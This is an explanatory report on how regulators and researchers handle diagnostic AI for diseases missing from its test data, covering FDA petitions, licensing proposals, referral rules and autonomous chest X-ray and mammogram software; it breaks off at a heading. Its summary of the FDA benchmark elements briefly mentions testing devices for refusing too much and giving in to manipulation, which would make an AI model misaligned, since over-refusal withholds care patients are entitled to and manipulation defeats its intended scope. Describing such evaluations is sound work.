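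People with rare diseases benefit least from a short list of conditions, because for many of their conditions nobody could collect the 140 or so positive scans that Aidoc had for each finding. Triage could leave these patients slightly worse off. Aidoc's software doesn't lower the priority of any scan, but when a radiologist opens a flagged scan early, the scans that were ahead of it wait longer, and one of them may show an emergency that isn't on the list.

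Manufacturers reply that a clinician still reads the whole study. Aidoc's indications for use make clinicians responsible for viewing the full images, and a2z Radiology AI states that the physician reviews the complete scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis. On this view, a patient with an unlisted disease gets the same reading as before, while a patient with a listed one gets extra help. This is a good answer if radiologists search as carefully with the software as without it, which only experiments can establish. The argument doesn't apply to patients screened with IDx-DR, because no clinician reads their photographs, and it wouldn't apply to software that reported scans as normal on its own.

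### The petition to skip premarket review

Validating and clearing each new use takes time and money. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes software for chest X-rays and brain CT, asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. Under the terms summarised in the Federal Register (2025), a company with an earlier clearance could release new detection, diagnosis or triage products without submitting them first. New triage software would require an earlier triage clearance. For detection or diagnosis products, a clearance in any of three related categories would be enough. Companies would have had to monitor performance after release, provide training and keep meeting the existing testing requirements, but the FDA would no longer have checked their evidence in advance.

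The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, didn't oppose the petition outright. But its members doubted that clearance of one product showed that a company could handle other body parts, scan types or findings. They also feared that hospitals would have to check the software themselves, work that brings hospitals no dedicated payment, and were unsure how an exemption might affect doctors' liability. In a separate explanation of the petition, the College noted that companies would have more freedom in choosing how to test, including whether to run the reader studies the FDA usually recommends, which measure whether radiologists do better with the software.

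The College made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version of the exemption. Several would have limited it to products close to those a company had already cleared. Under these limits, a clearance for chest X-ray software wouldn't count towards chest CT, and one for a narrow model generally wouldn't count towards a general-purpose foundation model. But the College accepted that experience with chest CT could count towards detection software for abdominal CT. It also asked for compulsory participation in an independent national registry and for a public summary of each exempt product, since the documents that companies file for 510(k) are the main public source on how well these devices work. RSNA opposed the exemption altogether, arguing that monitoring after release was not developed enough to replace review beforehand.

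The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that the expertise, data collection and reference standard behind one indication may not suit another. It had also reviewed all the clearances under one product code over several years. It had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point, each time partly because of weaknesses in the testing or results, even though many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a device went wrong. For instance, when software flags a possible cancer on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy.

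In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai responded that if every submission has problems, the FDA should re-examine the standard of evidence it demands. The company has a commercial interest in a lower standard, and the holds alone can't show whether companies test badly or the FDA asks for too much. But the holds do weaken the petition's central assumption, because companies with an earlier clearance still had problems with their next submission.

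Harrison.ai also complains that the current system keeps some detection capabilities off the market. It describes software used abroad that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while its own nine US clearances cover 13 indications across chest X-rays and brain CT. It also points out that the FDA doesn't systematically track how often manufacturers respond to the agency's feedback by dropping findings from a product. When a company drops a finding, outsiders can't tell whether the model was bad at detecting it or the company had too few cases to prove that it was good.

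## The case for inferring skill on untested conditions from tested ones

A medical licence covers far more diseases than the exams that lead to it. Exam boards ask about a sample of diseases, senior doctors supervise the trainee with whichever patients come in, and the new doctor may then treat someone with a disease that never came up in the exams or the training. Supporters of extrapolation want regulators to treat broad diagnostic AI similarly. A regulator would test a sample of the model's skills, allow its use under supervision and retest it from time to time. If it did well, the regulator would infer that it could handle most untested conditions.

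The argument is strongest for models that write free text. Aidoc could test 11 findings one by one because its software reports only those 11. A model that can name any disease has no fixed list of findings to test, and a label limiting it to tested conditions won't stop it from naming others. A rule that allows only tested claims would also permanently keep many rare diseases off the label.

### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

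*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposed a licence and cited a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe medicines without human approval. Its writers thought independent practice might still be a stretch, but doctors were already using language models to help with diagnosis and treatment, while the FDA's device rules had mostly dealt with narrow tasks.

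Under the licensing plan, a developer would obtain a licence for the base model, the general model on which products are built. The licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice and set minimum performance thresholds, according to CHLPI's *FDA Approval for AI Isn't Working. What About Medical Licenses Instead?* Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes "digital boards" that would receive complaints and could put a model on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. The boards would also keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the model had a restricted licence or did higher-risk work, and the developer would become liable as the model gained autonomy.

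Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar case in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. According to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026), they argued that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction with a generative tool before release. They proposed that a tool meet the standard of doctors' certification exams, then work under expert clinicians as a resident does, and later retrain and recertify. The FDA could run this system, or a new public-private national board could certify tools and withdraw certificates. They don't regard medical training as a literal blueprint, and they acknowledge that the system would need a great deal of research, money and new institutions.

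The proposal would also need people to supervise the tools. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, told Craven that the proposal suits tools that keep changing. But she thought it unrealistic to ask overstretched clinicians to audit every output, and she wanted validation to include community clinics and home care as well as academic hospitals.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also endorsed licensing in *JAMA* in 2026. According to Penn LDI, they consider licensing most important for AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out without supervision. Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a related proposal in 2025. Rajpurkar's own company, a2z Radiology AI, instead tested a2z-Drafter's findings one by one, by his account.

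Patel's employer develops generative models, and Rajpurkar's company sells diagnostic software. Both companies could benefit from a licence that spared developers from collecting cases of each disease. This doesn't make the argument wrong. Academics make it too, including Bressman and colleagues, who come from universities in the United States and Germany, according to HealthExec's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*.

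The proposals agree more on the career path than on who or what would follow it. Bressman and colleagues would have the base model follow it, but two products built on the same model can perform very differently because each adds its own instructions, reference documents and safety filters. Licensing the base model would therefore require inferring from the model to the product, as well as from tested diseases to untested ones.

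### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explores a competency assessment for devices built on generative AI. The FDA requests comment on 26 questions. It states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and doesn't address whether current law would allow the approaches described.

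Comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 were due by October 19. The FDA received more than 500, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Formal policy may be months or years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance took years to follow.

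Until then, existing device law applies. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc device that uses a language model, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, and it has long campaigned for some of the ideas in the FDA's discussion paper.

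The FDA has traditionally relied on extensive tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the discussion paper (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA is therefore considering an assessment loosely inspired by how clinicians qualify. Unlike the approach of Bressman and colleagues, it would assess the finished device as users will encounter it.

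#### The risk grid

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its place on a grid. The horizontal axis shows how independently the device acts. It runs from information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a heart-risk score, through advice that points to a particular action, to action under a clinician's supervision and finally full autonomy. The vertical axis shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. (A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens mistakenly refers to an incorrect *input*.)

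In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though the device only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.

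The user matters too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether patients face more risk than professionals because they are less able to judge an answer, and raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. A conversation may also shift gradually from general information to instructions.

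The poison ivy example shows how a condition missing from the reference data could make a device's placement on the grid wrong. Advice to use a poison ivy cream is low-risk if the rash is poison ivy, but it could delay treatment if the rash is the first sign of a rare and dangerous disease. A manufacturer that judged the consequences only from the conditions it had in mind would place the device too low. Covington observes that the paper also leaves open how much evidence each part of the grid would require and how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

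#### Ten kinds of benchmark

The first part of the assessment, benchmarking, would consist of standard tests that don't involve patient care. The paper proposes ten elements, and the manufacturer would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk. The table summarises the elements, based on Innolitics' account. The last applies only to agentic devices, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves.

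| Group | Element | What tests might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Slow escalation when a patient gets worse, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, drifting off task in a long conversation, refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where knowledge is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
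| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Possible diagnoses left out, settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions, failure to notice impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language patients can't follow, pressure, encouragement to rely too heavily on the device |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Answers that change when the same question is repeated or reworded |
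| Generalisability | Subgroups | Worse results for some populations, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Acting safely | Missed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

Three of these elements are the most relevant to untested conditions. Scope tests check whether a device keeps to its intended use when a user tries to trick it or gradually leads it elsewhere. They work well for a boundary the device can detect, such as a skin-care assistant that shouldn't give advice on insulin. They help less when a patient appears to be within scope but has an undiagnosed disease. The paper also treats excessive refusal as a failure, so a manufacturer couldn't pass by making its device decline every unusual case.

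Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. Calibration could protect patients whose conditions are missing from the reference data, provided the model's confidence falls on those conditions. But developers can measure calibration only on cases with known answers, and good calibration on those cases doesn't guarantee good calibration on others.

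Robustness tests repeat a question, rephrase it, reorder its information or place it at the end of a long conversation. A model whose diagnosis depends on the wording is unlikely to be reliable on diseases it hasn't been tested on. Consistent answers don't show that a model is reliable, because it can give the same wrong diagnosis every time.

The paper proposes that manufacturers choose their methods and pass marks in advance. Judges, including language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The paper also warns that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or contaminated, meaning that the model was trained on the questions. Contamination is a particular concern for rare diseases, because many of the known cases are in published reports that may have been in a model's training data. One remedy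 is for outside organisations to keep the test cases secret. The FDA is considering this, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device will perform with real users and patients, so the second part of the assessment is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

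1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on records of past patients, with synthetic cases added where real data is scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on current patients but hides the results from those treating them.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients under a plan written in advance, sometimes with random assignment.

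Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA also asks how to set sample sizes for study designs that aren't meant to estimate the usual measures of effectiveness.

These approaches would differ greatly in how well they cover rare diseases. Shadow deployment includes whichever patients happen to arrive, so even a long run may not include any cases of a very rare condition. Most prospective studies would have the same problem. A retrospective evaluation can use rare cases from archives, but only those that somebody diagnosed. Actors can describe the symptoms of any disease in a textbook, but they can't supply a scan of it, and their scripts will probably resemble the textbook more than real patients do.

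#### The comparison with clinicians

Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer to score against. The paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). If a clinician will use the device, the fair comparison may be between the clinician using it and the clinician working alone. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare the device with what the patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

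For a rare disease, the result could depend on whom the device is compared with. The median clinician may never have seen the disease, so a device could match that clinician and still miss most cases. A panel of specialists would set a higher standard. A panel can also give an opinion on cases that no biopsy or genetic test has settled, which would make it possible to test the device on some conditions missing from the reference data. But the panel may be wrong, so a device that agrees with it isn't necessarily correct.

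### What the paper says about conditions without reference data

The paper acknowledges that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as quoted by Digital Health Insights. It compares this to how clinicians aren't tested on every situation they might meet. It also says manufacturers should consider how to evaluate and monitor a device for its specific intended use, so they would still have to show that a device with a good general score works for that use.

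A device that passes the tests may not work on a disease missing from them. None of the ten elements, as Innolitics lists them, measures performance on diseases left out of the reference data. The two elements in the generalisability group vary how a question is put and who the patient is, so a device could do well on both without facing an unfamiliar disease. Wilson Sonsini says the group is meant to check whether skills persist across the conditions a device is likely to encounter in practice, but a device is unlikely to encounter a disease that affects one person in a million.

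Other elements of the paper come closer to addressing uncovered conditions. A device that lists every plausible diagnosis, doesn't settle on one too early and hands the case over when unsure would be safer for a patient with such a condition, even if it couldn't name the disease. Synthetic cases, which the paper allows, could also widen coverage. The FDA asks how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data, which is a serious problem for rare diseases because there are so few real cases to check against. A separate question in the paper is whether monitoring after release could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

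### Objections from lawyers, industry and doctors

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target* on the FDA Law Blog, argues that the paper discusses the standards a generative device should meet but doesn't explain how to write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary. Design inputs are written requirements for what a device must do, and manufacturers normally begin with them and derive their pass marks from them. Lenz thinks the paper should arguably have dealt with them before discussing risk or testing. For a general diagnostic model, one design input would be the list of diseases it must recognise. Without that list, a manufacturer can choose an exam that its device will pass.

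Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out, and isn't sure the new names help. If Lenz is right, the methods differ less from current practice than the comparison with doctors suggests. The new part would be using a sample of skills to support a much wider claim.

Some in industry reject the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents makers of both devices and foundation models, asks the FDA to judge performance on specific tasks and not to imply that a system has general, human-like competence. But its examples of tasks are gathering information, forming an assessment, choosing treatments and recognising when to escalate, which are also general skills. A test of "forming an assessment" still has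 to use some diseases and leave out others, so the Chamber's approach also relies on extrapolating from tested diseases to untested ones.

Rittenberg (2025) and two co-authors were more sympathetic in an editorial published with Bressman and colleagues' proposal. They considered existing rules adequate for many single-purpose tools but saw a problem with generative models, which people use in many settings and which may keep changing. They thought it would be difficult, under licensing, to decide who is responsible and to make sure that regulators have the necessary expertise. In the United States, the states license doctors, and some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

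### How far the comparison with doctors holds

A medical exam can be short because its writers know a lot about the students taking it. The students have spent years learning the same anatomy and physiology, and they have ordinary common sense. A student who correctly diagnoses a collapsed lung on an X-ray has almost certainly learned what a lung looks like, and can use that knowledge to diagnose other diseases.

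A model may reach the same answer as a student in a different way. For example, the pneumothorax model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied struggled when the patient had no chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. A student who relied so heavily on signs of treatment would be very unusual, and an examiner would have no reason to check for it. Language models also make errors that human experts rarely would, such as the real but irrelevant references that Ahmed and colleagues found. Someone who read only the medical text might have thought the model competent.

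Rittenberg and co-authors see more similarity, arguing that generative models work with probabilities and so may make mistakes much like human ones, for example from gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement. That plausibly describes many errors, but for an exam to predict performance on untested diseases, models and doctors also have to fail on similar cases. If a model sometimes fails on a case that any doctor would find easy, an exam designed around what doctors find hard could miss the problem. The drain example shows that such failures happen in a narrow image model, but not how common they are in the much broader models that the licensing proposals address. Experiments that withhold a disease from training test more directly whether skill carries over.

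A model could get a perfect exam result and still fail on many diseases. Suppose examiners draw 60 diseases at random from Orphanet's list of 6,527, give the model one case of each, and it gets all 60 right. By the rule of three, the model could still fail every time on nearly 5% of the list, or about 320 diseases, and the examiners wouldn't know which ones. They would also need a case with a known answer for every disease they drew, so a real exam would mostly leave out conditions missing from the reference data. Its result would apply to those conditions only if they were no harder for the model, which is the point in dispute.

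Supporters rightly reply that nobody holds doctors to this standard. Few doctors see enough cases of any one rare disease for anyone to calculate their sensitivity, but society licenses them anyway. A model that misses half the cases of a rare disease would be an improvement if the doctors now seeing those patients miss more. On this view, requiring AI to be tested on 60 cases of each disease protects patients from the model's errors but leaves them exposed to doctors' errors, which nobody has measured.

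The reply is weaker when a model is widely used. Doctors differ, so a patient whose disease one doctor overlooks may get the right diagnosis from the next. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, it may overlook the disease in all of them, and a second opinion from the same model adds little. An error rate that is acceptable in one doctor can therefore do more harm in such a model. Colleagues, specialists and follow-up visits can also catch a doctor's errors, but a model that works alone has none of these checks unless somebody builds them in.

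Software can be tested more thoroughly than a person. A model can answer many thousands of questions, whereas a person tires after a few hundred, and it can repeat the whole exam after every update. Examiners can also change one detail of a case at a time, for example by removing the mention of a chest drain, to find out what an answer depends on. This would expose many shortcuts that an ordinary medical exam would miss. A model's exam could, and probably should, be far longer than a doctor's and include more unusual questions.

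Doctors also don't have to recognise every disease to be safe. A family doctor who has never heard of a patient's metabolic disorder can notice that the symptoms don't fit anything familiar and refer the patient to a specialist. This habit is much of the reason people trust a general licence. If a model could reliably do the same, regulators would need to know much less about how well it diagnoses diseases it hasn't been tested on.

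## The case for referring uncovered cases to a clinician

A diagnostic model doesn't have to cover every disease if it handles only the cases it almost always gets right and refers the rest to a clinician, as a family doctor refers a patient with an unfamiliar rash to a specialist. If this works, a clinician still reads the case of any patient whose disease is missing from the reference data, and nobody has to find 60 test cases of that disease.

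Even a model of modest skill could be useful in this role, because so many images show nothing wrong. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Software that cleared only the easiest fifth of images would give radiologists more time for the rest. A hospital could make the software more cautious by raising the confidence required to clear an image.

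### When to refer a case

The basic rule for referral dates from 1970 and carries the name of its author, Chow. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the costs involved. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, C_e the cost of a wrong answer and C_r the cost of a human reading. A correct answer costs nothing. Issuing the model's answer then has an expected cost of p × C_e, while referring the case costs C_r. Referral is cheaper when

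p × C_e > C_r, or equivalently p > C_r / C_e

This version assumes the clinician is always right. If the clinician is wrong with probability q, the expected loss from referral is C_r + q × C_e, and referral is worthwhile only when p exceeds q by more than C_r / C_e.

Suppose a reading costs £10 and wrongly clearing a patient costs £2,000. The threshold is then 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The table divides 10,000 imaginary X-rays into four groups by the probability that a "normal" report would be wrong.

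| Chance that "normal" is wrong | X-rays | Expected misses if cleared | Cost of those misses | Cost of reading instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | £6,000 | £30,000 |
| 0.4% | 2,000 | 8 | £16,000 | £20,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | £1,800,000 | £30,000 |

The cheapest policy, at £72,000, is for the software to clear the first two groups and a radiologist to read the other two. Having a radiologist read everything would cost £100,000. Under the cheapest policy, the software handles half the X-rays and makes 11 errors, an error rate of 0.22% among the cases it clears. If it also cleared the third group, it would handle 70% of the X-rays, but the error rate would rise to 0.73% and the total cost to £132,000. The result depends heavily on the cost of a miss. At £20,000 per miss, the threshold would drop to 0.05% and the software shouldn't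 clear any X-rays.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold a case is on. But Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong.

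Uncovered conditions can cause this kind of error. In the example, suppose the 0.1% estimate for the first group counts only the diseases the model was trained to detect, and another 0.6% of these patients have some other disease that a radiologist would see. The true chance of error is 0.7%, so a radiologist should read these X-rays. The model would clear all 3,000 and miss disease in 18 more patients than expected.

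### The trade-off on real X-rays

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, a 2024 study led by the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner, measured the trade-off on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 730 of them unremarkable. The researchers set a commercial program to three levels of sensitivity for detecting the other 1,231. The study reports how many unremarkable X-rays the program cleared at each level, and the other figures are calculated from that number.

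| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays cleared | Errors among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% | under 1% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% | 6% |

The last step is a poor bargain. Going from 99% to 98% sensitivity correctly clears 41 more X-rays but adds about 12 misses.

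Radiologists also miss findings, and the hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of only 87.2%. When the researchers set the program to the same sensitivity, it made 27 critical misses, compared with 14 in the reports. Plesner thinks the reports had fewer because radiologists take the patient's situation into account, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Matching a radiologist's sensitivity is therefore not enough. The program needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% before its critical misses were no more common than those in the reports.

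### Learning when to refer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how well the clinician would do on the same case. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns from past cases whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published the following year.

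CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the correct answer, for example from a biopsy. It estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score. Because there are few positive cases, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. It then refers new cases to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. A setting controls how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity. The diagnostic model itself doesn't change, so a hospital could add CoDoC to software it has already bought.

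The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each case and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that system, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while detecting as many cancers, and it cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. It also improved three of five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The researchers showed that no referral rule could have significantly improved the other two.

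These results provide little evidence about rare diseases. The data used to fit the breast-screening rule had 12,169 cases and 243 cancers, so they probably included no example of a tumour type that accounts for one breast cancer in a thousand. CoDoC also receives only the score, so a healthy woman and a woman with an unfamiliar tumour get the same decision if their scores are the same. The rule reflects how reliable that score is on average, and a very rare disease hardly affects the average.

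Other methods of learning to defer, some older than CoDoC, can base the decision on the image itself. A second model learns which images to refer, taking into account how serious errors are and how much of the expert's time referrals take. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tested this on medical images with readings by human experts, and notes that the two-stage version of the method previously had theoretical guarantees but no such demonstration. In principle, such a rule could treat the two women differently. But it learns where the diagnostic model goes wrong from that model's past errors, which include none on a condition absent from the past cases.

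Other recent papers describe the same limit. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), on models that interpret brain MRI, observes that developers fit referral methods to data that resembles the data the methods will be used on. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that a model may be highly confident in a wrong answer when an image fits a condition outside its list. Conformal prediction, a popular safeguard, gives a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those used for calibration. The set also can't include the right diagnosis if it isn't on the model's list.

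### Why "normal" is the hardest claim

A report of "normal" means that the image shows no disease at all, including diseases the program was never tested on, whereas a report of "pneumonia" is a claim about one disease. A program that reports only normal images therefore makes the broadest possible claim about uncovered conditions, even though "normal" seems like the most modest claim it could make.

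In the Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a program that scores ten chest abnormalities from 0 to 100. Its makers hadn't designed it to identify normal X-rays, so the researchers calculated a "normality" score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. If the highest score was 3, the normality score was 97. An X-ray showing a disease that raised none of the ten scores would therefore get a high normality score, however obvious the disease was to a radiologist.

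One patient had a CT-confirmed mass at the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. All three radiologists in the study classed the finding as urgent, but the program cleared the X-ray even at the stricter of two thresholds. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest this happened because the nearest item on the program's list, widening of the space between the lungs, covered only the upper part of that space.

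A model could instead learn what a healthy chest looks like and refer everything else, without needing a list of diseases. This is the best version of the referral argument, but it depends on whether models can recognise unfamiliar cases, and it requires a definition of healthy. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition for chest X-rays, and that an X-ray considered normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a young one. With a strict definition, the model would refer every old scar to a radiologist and save little work, but with a looser one it would learn to ignore some abnormalities, and a rare disease may look like one of them.

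A false "normal" also means that no radiologist reads the X-ray, though one might have corrected the error. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can still act on the symptoms, but only if they realise that a normal report doesn't rule out disease. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

### ChestLink

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced EU certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to the intended use reproduced in Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the software generates the final report if it is confident that an X-ray has no finding that needs action, and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit recommends starting with an audit of the hospital's old X-rays, then a period of supervised use. The current version can label 75 findings on the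 X-rays it refers, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* by Sectra, a Swedish imaging company that has since bought Oxipit.

Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. Hospital studies have found less. In RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), an earlier study by Plesner and colleagues, the software correctly cleared 120 of 1,529 X-rays, or 7.8%. The rate was higher for outpatients, at 11.6%. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, identifies the software as ChestLink. A much larger comparison in Birmingham, England, covered 82,761 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Patients did not depend on the software's answers in either study.

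The same is true of *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), in which another program, Annalise CXR, ran silently at five NHS hospital sites for a year. The table compares these studies with the Dutch one.

| Program and setting | X-rays | Cleared | Clinically important misses | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 1 | Chest radiologists reread every X-ray |
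| ChestLink, Birmingham | 82,761 | about 10,000 (12%) | 15 | Routine reports |
| Annalise CXR, five NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 | Routine reports, with expert review of disagreements |
| Lunit, Netherlands, strict threshold | 1,670 | 314 (19%) | 15 | Chest radiologists reread every X-ray |
| Lunit, Netherlands, default threshold | 1,670 | 753 (45%) | 109 | Chest radiologists reread every X-ray |

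The studies defined an important miss differently, so the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking. Studies that rely on routine reports also leave out anything that both the software and the original reader missed, which is likely to include rare diseases. The choice of denominator can also make the risk look smaller. Storey and colleagues give a miss rate of 0.05% of all X-rays (31 of 63,083), but the rate was 0.25% among the patients whom the software cleared.

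These studies provide little evidence about rare conditions, and none was large enough to measure performance on a very rare one. ChestLink's one critical miss in Denmark was pneumonia, which the hospital's own report had also missed. Most of the misses in the NHS trial were subtle or overlapping lesions. The hilar mass in the Netherlands is the clearest example of a finding outside a program's list.

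A very low error rate among cleared cases can also hide a large failure. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of autonomous chest X-ray sorting. In one study, from India, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays, and only 0.1% of those it cleared were abnormal. But abnormalities were so rare that these errors made up a third of all the abnormal X-rays. If a disease occurs in one patient in 100,000, software could miss every case and add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate.

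Vasilev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. They rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, and one of the most favourable studies was their own.

A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, already uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. This is probably one of the safer settings, since most people who come for a check-up are healthy. However, someone with an early, unusual disease may have no symptoms to prompt a second look. Nash and colleagues write that autonomous reporting remains illegal in the UK because medical radiation rules require a human to sign off each report.

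### Vara

In September 2026 Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers organised screening programmes and excludes women who come in with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

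The claim is narrower than ChestLink's, because a normal screening mammogram shows no sign of breast cancer, while a normal chest X-ray shows no sign of disease in the lungs, heart, bones or other parts of the chest. The uncovered conditions in mammography are mainly unusual tumours, or common ones that look unusual.

Vara's announcement doesn't give the share of mammograms that the software clears or the number of cancers it misses when working alone. The company points to PRAIM, a study published in 2025 and conducted at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists who used Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while those who didn't use it found 5.7. But The Next Web notes that PRAIM tested AI as a support for two human readers, and that radiologists chose when to use it. The study is therefore good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but weak evidence about how it performs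 without them.

Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. ATMON sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment, technical faults, the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for more tests. If any of these moves outside set limits, it returns the site to full human reading.

This should work well for a problem that affects many women, such as a new scanner that changes how images look, but it offers much less protection against a gap in the reference data. A site that screens 10,000 women would find about 67 cancers at PRAIM's detection rate, and chance commonly moves that number by eight in either direction. If the software missed every case of a tumour type that makes up 1% of breast cancers, the number would fall by less than one.

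### The radiology societies

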